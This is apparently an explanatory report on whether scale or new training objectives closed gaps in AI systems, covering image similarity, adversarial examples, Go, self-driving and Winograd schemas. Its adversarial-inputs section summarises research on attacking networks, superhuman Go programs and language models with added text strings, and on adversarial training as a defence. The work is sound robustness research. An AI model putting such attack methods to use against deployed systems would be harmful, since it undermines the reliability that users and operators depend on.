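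A model can beat the human score because the "correct" answer is the majority's, and individuals often disagree with it. The models had trained on odd-one-out questions, which could have made this test too easy, but they also improved on other measures of similarity. On questions about broadly different things, their uncertainty began to correlate with how long people took to answer. With only one labelled example of each category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Training on similarity also improved robustness, raising accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A by up to 9.5 points.

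Similarity judgements belong under *new signal*. Extra training on existing models, with no change to their architectures, achieved what a sixteen-fold range in the number of captioned pictures had not. *Scale* is a secondary label because the teacher needed a strong pretrained model to start from. The models still performed slightly below the human level on questions about things within one category.

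### Multimodal models, counting and distance

General-purpose models have replaced specialised image classifiers for much of their work. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran their new similarity test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading 2025 model that handles both text and images. It did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models before the extra training, but substantially worse than the models after it. Very large-scale learning from language had therefore not supplied the missing structure by then.

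Networks also still differ from people in how they process the simplest parts of a picture. *MAME*, a study that adjusts images according to people's responses, found that a network's high-level features matched human perception better than its low-level ones. This difference matters little for naming objects, but it is a reason not to treat a high recognition score as evidence that a network sees as people do.

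These models have been worse at spatial questions than at naming objects. In 2021 OpenAI reported that CLIP was only slightly better than guessing at counting objects and at judging how close the nearest car was. One possible reason is that captions rarely contain such information. People who post a photo of a street seldom mention how far away the nearest car is, so a model can match the photo to its caption without working out the distance.

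Three years later, the BLINK benchmark tested models on tasks such as deciding which of two marked points was closer to the camera. People averaged 95.7% and GPT-4V 51.3%, while guessing would score about 38%. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these scores do not show how large the gap is in 2026. If developers narrowed it by training on more captioned pictures, that would count as *scale*, while training on measured distances or on the results of a robot's movements would count as *new signal*.

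## Adversarial inputs in vision and Go

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a program get it wrong. An altered photograph usually looks unchanged to a person. The attacker searches for the change that does the most harm, whereas a photograph of a chair lying on its side is unusual only by chance. A program can therefore be very good on average and still fail whenever an attacker wants it to.

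Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. Under the usual rule, an attacker may change each number by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined an ordinary network that labelled 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it still labelled correctly under a set of strong attacks, was 0%.

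### Why a low average error is not enough

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, E[L(θ, x, y)], where θ is the network's parameters, x is a picture and y is its label. The average is taken over pictures like those in the training set, which almost never include maliciously altered ones, so a network can get every altered picture wrong and still have a low average loss.

Random noise would not expose the problem either. Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "dog" using a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each number moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all shift the sum the same way, moving it by 0.96, about 55 times as much. Real networks are more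 complicated, but small changes can add up in much the same way.

Training on more varied data did not fix this. CLIP performed well on unusual photographs but is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until CLIP matched it strongly to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". The resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one kind of scene varied in about 20. Replacing the phrase with a meaningless string of letters gave similar results. If CLIP matches such a wide range of images to "bedroom", almost any picture is probably close to one of them.

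Making networks larger did not fix this vulnerability either. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked undefended vision networks of three sizes. The largest had a mean average precision (a score out of 100%) of 88.91% on unaltered pictures, but every attack reduced the scores of all three to below 1.6%.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a different objective:

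min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

δ is the change to the picture, and ε is the most that any one number in the picture may change. The inner part finds the allowed change that makes the loss highest, and the outer part chooses parameters that keep that loss low. If the highest loss near a picture is small enough, no allowed change can fool the network on it.

Nobody can check every possible δ, so adversarial training searches for a bad one. On CIFAR-10, one round went as follows:

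1. Take a picture of a cat and change every number at random within the limit of 8. A colour value of 120 might become 117.
2. Work out whether raising or lowering each number would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction.
3. Repeat until there have been seven such steps, without going beyond the limit. If the loss keeps favouring a higher value, 117 rises to 127 in five steps and then stops at 128.
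4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture, with "cat" still as the right answer.

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 95% on the original picture and 5% on the altered one, the ordinary loss is 0.05 and the adversarial loss is 3.00. Ordinary training would hardly change the network, while adversarial training would make a much larger correction. In the next round, the attack is run on the updated network, so the altered pictures keep changing as the network improves.

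Mądry and colleagues found that this objective also needed larger networks. When trained against strong attacks, small networks gave every picture the same label, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. A simple boundary may separate cats from dogs, but separating all the slightly altered versions as well takes a more complicated one. Larger networks trained without the new objective gained some protection, but only against a weak, single-step attack. Training on that attack was not enough either, because when the changes were large, the networks learned to recognise its particular alterations and remained defenceless against stronger attacks.

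The best CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. An ordinary network of the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures, so the protection lowered accuracy on those pictures by about 8 points.

### What more compute buys on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether adversarial training needed only more compute. This training searches for changes to a picture that fool the network, and a ten-step search makes each training step take about nine times as much compute. The team trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures. They then fitted a formula like the one Hoffmann and colleagues used for language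 models, with extra terms for the quality of the generated pictures.

They used the formula to divide compute better between network size and data. With the same training compute as the previous record holder, a network less than a third as large scored about one point higher. A larger run reached 73.71% robust accuracy. But the formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

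That much compute is impractical for now. It is about 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, though fivefold growth a year would close that gap in about five years. The projected requirement is unreliable because it extrapolates eight or nine orders of magnitude beyond the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained.

To check whether people could do better than 90%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else, such as a convincing picture of the wrong animal. Leaving these out raised the human score to 96.46% and the network's to 79.49%. Some pictures in the standard test are therefore impossible to classify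 correctly, but the gap between people and the network is about 17 points with or without them. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the attacks were designed to fool only the network.

Progress since then has been slow. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 75.28% without retraining, by suppressing small variations in the internal signals of an already robust network. The best result from 2025 is 74.97%, which *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) achieved with a vision transformer. A smaller transformer scored 71.31%, a larger one scored 72.17%, and training the larger one five times as long brought it to 74.97%. More scale still helps once the objective is in place, but large increases add only a few points.

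| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network tested by Salvatore and colleagues | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The 2017 figure comes from a weaker test than the later figures do, so the improvement is probably larger than it looks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, and the network from Amini and colleagues was still the most robust. It was 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary network on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks were an average of 13 points less accurate, even though the attacker could change each number by only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

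### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go seems a much better place than vision to look for worst-case reliability. Go programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and guarding against a trap doesn't have to make a program worse at the rest of the game. Training also includes an opponent that plays to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacking programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program trained by self-play. Amateurs could beat the attackers, which won by luring KataGo into serious blunders that a person would not make. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also worked on other superhuman programs.

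In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, already used by KataGo's developer, added positions from known attacks to the program's self-play training. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was a new program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from convolutional networks. The researchers trained new attackers against each finished program.

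| Defence | Positions searched per move | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

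The defences helped. After nine rounds, the program beat the earlier attackers almost every time, and attacks that worked against a shallow search often failed against a deeper one. The attacker that won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when it searched 4,096. But other attackers still won often at 65,536, and finding a new attack took much less compute than training the defence. The 91% attacker used 6% as much compute as the program it beat, and the 81% attacker used less than 5%.

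Most of the successful attacks exploited variations of the same weakness. People who understand the original trap can easily handle the variations, but the programs seem to have learned each one separately. Since changing the architecture did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. The program's opponents share its blind spots, so self-play is unlikely to expose them, and the program learns to beat those opponents rather than the one best able to exploit it.

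They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. Producing that collection is difficult because, in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

### Does size protect language models?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, made by adding short strings of text to their inputs. Most of the tests were simple classification tasks, so that small and large models would do similarly well without an attack. The attack success rate was the share of correct answers that an attack turned into wrong ones.

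Without special training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. When they sorted spam from ordinary email, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When they compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

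Adversarial training worked much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute. They also resisted attacks better when the added text appeared in a slightly different place, though no model resisted reliably when it came at the start of the input. At every size tested, doubling both sides' compute favored the attacker. That advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but the experiments did not reach that point.

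In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the data to see how defensive training scales with model size. For models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed to reduce attack success on the spam task to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for defensive training, compared with ten times as much for its original training. This is encouraging, although the smaller models followed a different training schedule that may have made them appear to need more defensive compute. The result also depended on the attacks used in training, as no model trained only on random strings reached the 10% target.

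Another possible defence is to give a model more computation at the time of use, because it can spend this checking an input against its instructions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this works less well against altered images, even when the attacks are fairly weak. It proposes that a model needs some robustness from training before extra computation can help much.

### A new objective and an open gap

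This case counts mainly as *new signal*. The labels on the pictures stayed the same, but training minimized the worst loss near each picture instead of the loss on the picture itself. In image recognition, that change produced robustness to adversarial inputs that larger networks and more varied photographs had not. *Scale* is secondary, because adversarial training fails in small networks and still improves with more compute.

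The new objective has not been enough to close the gap. The best defended CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked pictures, even though the defender knows in advance exactly which changes are allowed. In Go and in language tasks, defences often failed when the attack differed from those used in training. The objective is to protect against every allowed attack, but training can only use the attacks that its search finds.

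## Driving by imitation, simulated practice and restricted service areas

When a driving program learns from recordings of careful drivers, its own mistakes can take it into unfamiliar situations. If it steers slightly too far to the right, its next picture of the road is from a car close to the kerb. Careful drivers seldom get into that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. The program is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from its training data.

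This is the main weakness of imitation learning, which trains a program to copy recorded human actions. Imitation is otherwise an attractive way to teach driving, because most people drive well and every recorded mile provides thousands of examples.

### How small mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how bad the problem can get. Let ε be the probability that the program's choice differs from the expert's, measured in situations that the expert gets into. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Then

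J(program) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost of the drive. T is squared because there are T opportunities to make the first mistake, and each can spoil up to T decisions.

A 30-second drive with ten decisions a second has T = 300. If ε is 0.001 and every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, the program makes about 41 wrong decisions on average, within the bound of 90. If it always recovered immediately, it would average 0.3. Doubling the drive to one minute raises these averages to 149 without recovery and 0.6 with it.

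The bound is much better if the program has a low error rate in the situations that it gets into itself:

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + uεT

Here ε is the error rate in those situations, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If u is 5, the bound for the 30-second drive is 1.5. But u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is weakest for the most serious mistakes, such as collisions, because the expert cannot undo them.

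Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), aims for a low error rate in the program's own situations:

1. Record an expert driving and train the program to copy the recordings.
2. Let the program drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the program on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

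DAgger still trains the program to copy an expert, but the expert's answers in step 3 provide information that more training on the original recordings could not.

### ChauffeurNet's invented mistakes

Letting a half-trained program drive a real car is dangerous, so researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tried making up examples of driving mistakes for it to learn from. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) started with about 30 million examples of human driving, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. The network did not have to interpret camera images, because a separate system gave it an overhead map showing other road users as boxes. It used this map to predict where its own car should be over the next two seconds. Even with this help, a network trained only to imitate human drivers would get stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street or hit it.

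Imitation can also teach the wrong reason for an action. In the recordings, a car approaching a stop sign is usually already slowing down, so a network that receives the car's recent motion can learn to stop only if it is already slowing. That network will never begin to slow when it drives by itself. The team hid the car's past motion in half of the examples to prevent this.

The team then made three changes:

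- They altered recorded drives by moving the car up to half a metre and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to the original route.
- They added losses for overlapping another object or leaving the road. The recordings contained no collisions, but some of the altered drives did, so these losses had something to correct.
- They switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, which gave the new losses more influence.

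In 20 variations of one test, the car approached a bend off-centre and at an angle. The imitation-only program never recovered. Adding only the altered drives raised the success rate to half, and the program with all three changes recovered every time. When passing a parked car, the full program crashed in 10% of trials, while versions without the last change crashed in about half. All the versions used the same recordings, so the improvement cannot have come from more human driving. The full program also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues thought it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

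They also compared the programs' predictions with what human drivers did in 10,000 recorded examples. The imitation-only program's predictions were closer to the human paths than the full program's, though it drove far worse. This supports the "wrong thing" claim about scale, since lower prediction error did not mean better driving.

### Rewards for hard scenes

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added reinforcement learning. Their program practised in simulation and was trained to maximise

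E[Σ γᵗRₜ] + λ E[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the expected reward R over the drive, with γ set to 0.92 so that earlier rewards count more. The second is ordinary imitation, the log of the probability π that the program gives to the human driver's action a in situation s. The number λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Passing 0.4 metres from another vehicle costs 0.6 points at that step, so the program can learn from near misses as well as crashes.

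The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Another model rated how likely each scene was to lead to a crash or near miss. The programs in the table trained on the 10% of scenes rated most likely to do so. A failure means hitting something or leaving the road.

| Training signal | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to human driver |
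|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the program trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation programs. Over all scenes it had no advantage, and it drove shorter distances, so it may have been safer partly because it was more cautious. The program trained with reinforcement learning alone swerved and accelerated abruptly. A reward for avoiding collisions does not teach a program to drive as people do, so recordings of human driving are useful even when the program can practise in simulation.

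The simulation may have understated the benefit of reinforcement learning because other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react if the program did something different. In 15 of 40 sampled failures by the combined program, another vehicle hit it for this reason, compared with 6 of 40 for the better imitation program.

The choice of data mattered too. Imitation alone failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes after training on all 6.4 million segments, but in only 5.79% after training on 400,000 difficult ones. Most driving is uneventful, so training on more ordinary miles is an inefficient way to prepare for rare dangers.

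### Half a million hours of human driving

Later work at Waymo was more favourable to scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of human driving covering 5.6 million miles, about 310 times as many hours as ChauffeurNet. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, entirely by imitation. Each model received five seconds of traffic and predicted the movements of eight road users over the next eleven seconds, generating them one after another much as a language model generates words.

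The loss fell along a power law towards a constant. With ten times as much compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on 2.8 times as many examples. For the same compute, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving depends less on stored knowledge than language does, and that most of the data show ordinary situations such as driving straight.

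Baniodeh and colleagues then let the models drive in 30-second simulations. A drive failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute grew. Lower prediction error went with better driving, unlike in the ChauffeurNet experiment. The two results are compatible because the ChauffeurNet team compared programs with different objectives, while Baniodeh and colleagues kept the objective fixed and changed the scale.

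The compute budgets spanned only a little more than two orders of magnitude, which the team considers too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving failures. Their definition of failure also depends partly on resemblance to a human driver, and they did not compare imitation with reinforcement learning. A 20-minute trip would be a harder test because it has 40 times as many decisions as the simulation. Keeping Ross and colleagues' first bound at the same level would require an error rate 1,600 times lower, or 40 times lower if the program can recover from its errors. These are worst cases, and a competent program recovers from many of its small errors.

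Driving models can also be trained on other people's driving. For predicting the movements of Waymo's own car, ten miles of observations of other road users were as useful as two to three miles of the car's own recorded driving. That could make training data much cheaper to collect, although Waymo's vehicles recorded all of these observations.

### Learning to drive without human examples

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used no recorded driving. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users on variations of eight maps, all controlled by copies of one small network. Each copy receives rewards for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration.

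The weights on these rewards vary at random, so some simulated drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No copy receives another's settings, so the network has to cope with all these styles. This probably discourages private conventions, as shuffling the colours did in Hanabi.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimates the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the full run.

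The training signal stayed the same throughout, so the results show the effect of more practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge. After 100 million simulated steps, less than two minutes of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward and avoided collisions, but only those in the nearest lanes got through. After 10 billion, cars in the farthest lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all the cars merged reliably. Some harder manoeuvres, such as turning left across traffic without a signal, took up to a trillion steps to learn.

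The finished program beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, built from Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the team judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and the program's fault. But the other vehicles followed a simple formula for keeping their distance, even when their routes came from real drivers, so the benchmark gives little evidence of how the program would deal with people who respond to it.

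In its own simulator, the program averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. People in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The two figures are not comparable, because all the simulated drivers were copies of the program, set to put safety first, and they received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of working them out from camera images.

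Later studies have worked on these limits. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW with other software, intended for driving in Tartu, Estonia, did not match the original performance. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW trained entirely on synthetic maps. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for human-like driving, because programs that only maximise their own reward may be unpredictable to people. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains on simulated camera views and replaces reinforcement learning with a version of DAgger, which needs less experience.

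### What compute and practice each contributed

ChauffeurNet is the clearest evidence for a change of objective, because it changed the losses and altered examples but kept the same recordings. Lu and colleagues also trained their programs on the same recordings, but practising in simulation takes extra compute, so their comparison isolates the objective less well. Practice with rewards still helped most in dangerous scenes, where human examples are scarce. Baniodeh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for scale, since they changed only the models' size, data and compute.

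In GIGAFLOW, the effects of compute and practice are hard to separate, because more compute means more simulated driving. With the same rewards, the simulated cars were crashing after a minute of training and merging reliably after a day, so the rewards alone were not enough. But the extra compute also trained the program on the consequences of its own mistakes, which a longer run on a fixed set of recordings would not have done. A decisive experiment would give imitation and reinforcement learning the same large amount of compute and test both on hard scenes in which other drivers react.

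### Driving anywhere and driving in a service area

Many people expected a self-driving car to take them anywhere, but none of these experiments measures that ability. The engineering organisation SAE International classes a car as Level 5 if it can drive wherever a person could. A Level 4 car can drive without a person ready to take over, but only under conditions that its developer specifies, such as certain streets or weather. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises.

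Robotaxis are Level 4. Waymo planned to map the streets of a German city and test its cars there with specialist drivers at the wheel before carrying passengers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). A human visitor with a driving licence could hire a car and drive there the same day. Limiting the service area makes unfamiliar situations rarer, because the company can study the streets in advance and decline trips that leave the area.

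Waymo's cars can also contact remote staff when a scene is confusing. The staff answer questions or suggest a path, but the car still controls its own steering and brakes. The service can be safe and useful, but a count of driverless miles includes trips on which a person helped.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

In September 2026, Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of additional coverage in five markets, about as much as Tesla's whole service area in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its vehicles were driving 50 million autonomous miles every quarter, according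 to *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026).

Whether that is safer than human driving depends on which human crash rate is used. At the US average for police-reported crashes, people would have about 97 crashes in 50 million miles. At a rate that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite for San Francisco, one crash every 24,800 kilometres, they would have about 3,200. A fair comparison has to match both the roads and the severity of the crashes. Waymo's own researchers attempted this in 2025. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, they found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. A low average crash rate does not rule out specific faults. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after some of its cars had passed stopped school buses.

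Tesla's driverless service is at an earlier stage. On 3 September 2026, it began using a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, commercially in Austin. The same day, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that they met safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition, and its summary lists no crashes. Tesla still hoped to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of the year (Claims Journal, *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe*, 2026).

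### Brooks's predictions and the verdict

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted part of one city. That was too pessimistic, since Waymo's passengers were choosing their own destinations in several cities years before that. He also predicted that driverless taxis, even with designated stops, would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. Waymo is in about 14 cities, so he will probably be right about that.

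Robotaxi service belongs under *redefined task* when people present it as driving anywhere. It met the narrower standard in Brooks's 2032 prediction, but this does not show whether scale or a new signal was responsible, because robotaxis also depend on detailed maps, laser sensors and remote staff. The simulation experiments are more informative about training, and they support *new signal* first and *scale* second for handling rare dangers and recovering from mistakes. Waymo's scaling results are a good reason not to rule out imitation with much more data, but they do not show that it would be enough. Driving anywhere a person can, without premade maps or remote help, is still an open gap.

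## Sentence understanding and new combinations of known words

Most sentences a person reads are new, so a language program has to handle sentences that its training data did not contain. Critics thought programs lacked two things they would need for this: knowledge of the world, which readers use to work out what an ambiguous word means or a pronoun refers to, and a set of rules for combining familiar words in new ways.

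### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, tells a short story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make that choice.

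The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a program could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know the sizes that the story leaves out. When colleagues proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge, he called the idea "utterly chimerical", since it would take a universal encyclopedia. Even an encyclopedia might not be enough, because people also infer new facts when they need them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer such facts.

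Bar-Hillel admitted that an article might contain no sentence of this kind. But as long as some articles contained one, a person would have to check the translations. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that progress in hardware, programming and linguistics would never bring machine translation up to the standard of qualified translators. He reported that some people in the field thought it needed "a radical change in the whole approach".

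### Winograd schemas

Around 2010, the AI researcher Hector Levesque turned this kind of ambiguity into a test. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, offered it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair is:

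- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Readers can tell because they know that an object has to be smaller than its container. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a simple rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right half the time. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, they ruled out asking whether a racing car or a school bus was going "so fast", because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.

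*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016, with 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts. Most teams had programmed in the knowledge needed for the published examples, which did not help with new ones. The best entry scored 58%, and the organisers awarded no prizes, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Three years later, language models first trained on large amounts of ordinary text came close to human scores.

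| Year | System | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry | 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| May 2019 | Language model with extra training on pronouns | 273 schema sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Language model with extra training on WinoGrande | 273 schema sentences | 90.1% |
| November 2019 | The same method | WinoGrande | 79.1% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, shown a few examples | WinoGrande | 87.5% |

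People score about 95% on the schemas and 94% on WinoGrande, a larger replacement.

A language model can answer a schema without any special training. The tester replaces the pronoun with each candidate and compares the probabilities the model gives to the rest of the sentence. If the model gives "large" a probability of 30% after "because the trophy is too" and 10% after "because the suitcase is too", its answer is the trophy. If the probabilities for "small" are 5% and 40%, its answer is the suitcase.

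### Leaked questions and WinoGrande

High scores on the original schemas are weak evidence of common sense. Of the 273 sentences, 37 turned out to be solvable by association. In one, the reader must decide whether a fallen tree or the roof it crashed through needs to be "repaired", and association favors the roof because people repair roofs much more often than trees. Many of the questions had also leaked onto the web. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a count that found 58.2% of them in RedPajama, a public collection of training text.

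In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to build a harder test. They paid online workers to write 77,000 questions and kept the 53,000 that other workers could answer without relying on obvious associations. To find less obvious clues, they used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then used 64 very simple classifiers to predict the answers from those numbers. A question that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time probably contained a giveaway, and the team removed up to 500 such questions at a time.

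One of the questions WinoGrande removed was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". A program can answer it by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. On the questions that remained, the best system scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 examples and 59.4% after training on 800. GPT-4 later scored 87.5%, which is more impressive because it was given only a few examples.

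WinoGrande has problems too. Gevers and colleagues checked 1,267 of its questions and rejected 82, some for bad grammar and others because a simple association gave the answer away. They reworded the rest so that the blank came at the end, and every model they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 model, an open model from 2023, fell from 78% to 70%. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the drop, because only 22 of the questions appeared in RedPajama, a collection of training text, and models trained on it did not do significantly better on those questions.

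The drop may partly come from a change in scoring. The original wording is scored on the words after the blank, and the new wording on the probability of the candidate answers. Larger Llama 2 models still did better on the reworded questions, with the three versions scoring 58%, 62% and 70%. Pythia, an older family of smaller models, stayed at about 52% regardless of size, while its scores on the original questions rose. This would be expected if larger Pythia models were better at using clues in the original wording.

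Pronouns in ordinary text are a different test. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compared language models of up to 70 billion parameters with programs built to work out what pronouns refer to. Combining the two usually improved accuracy on both natural text and Winograd-style questions. So although these language models did well on schemas, they were not the best choice for every pronoun.

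### How predicting words can teach facts and grammar

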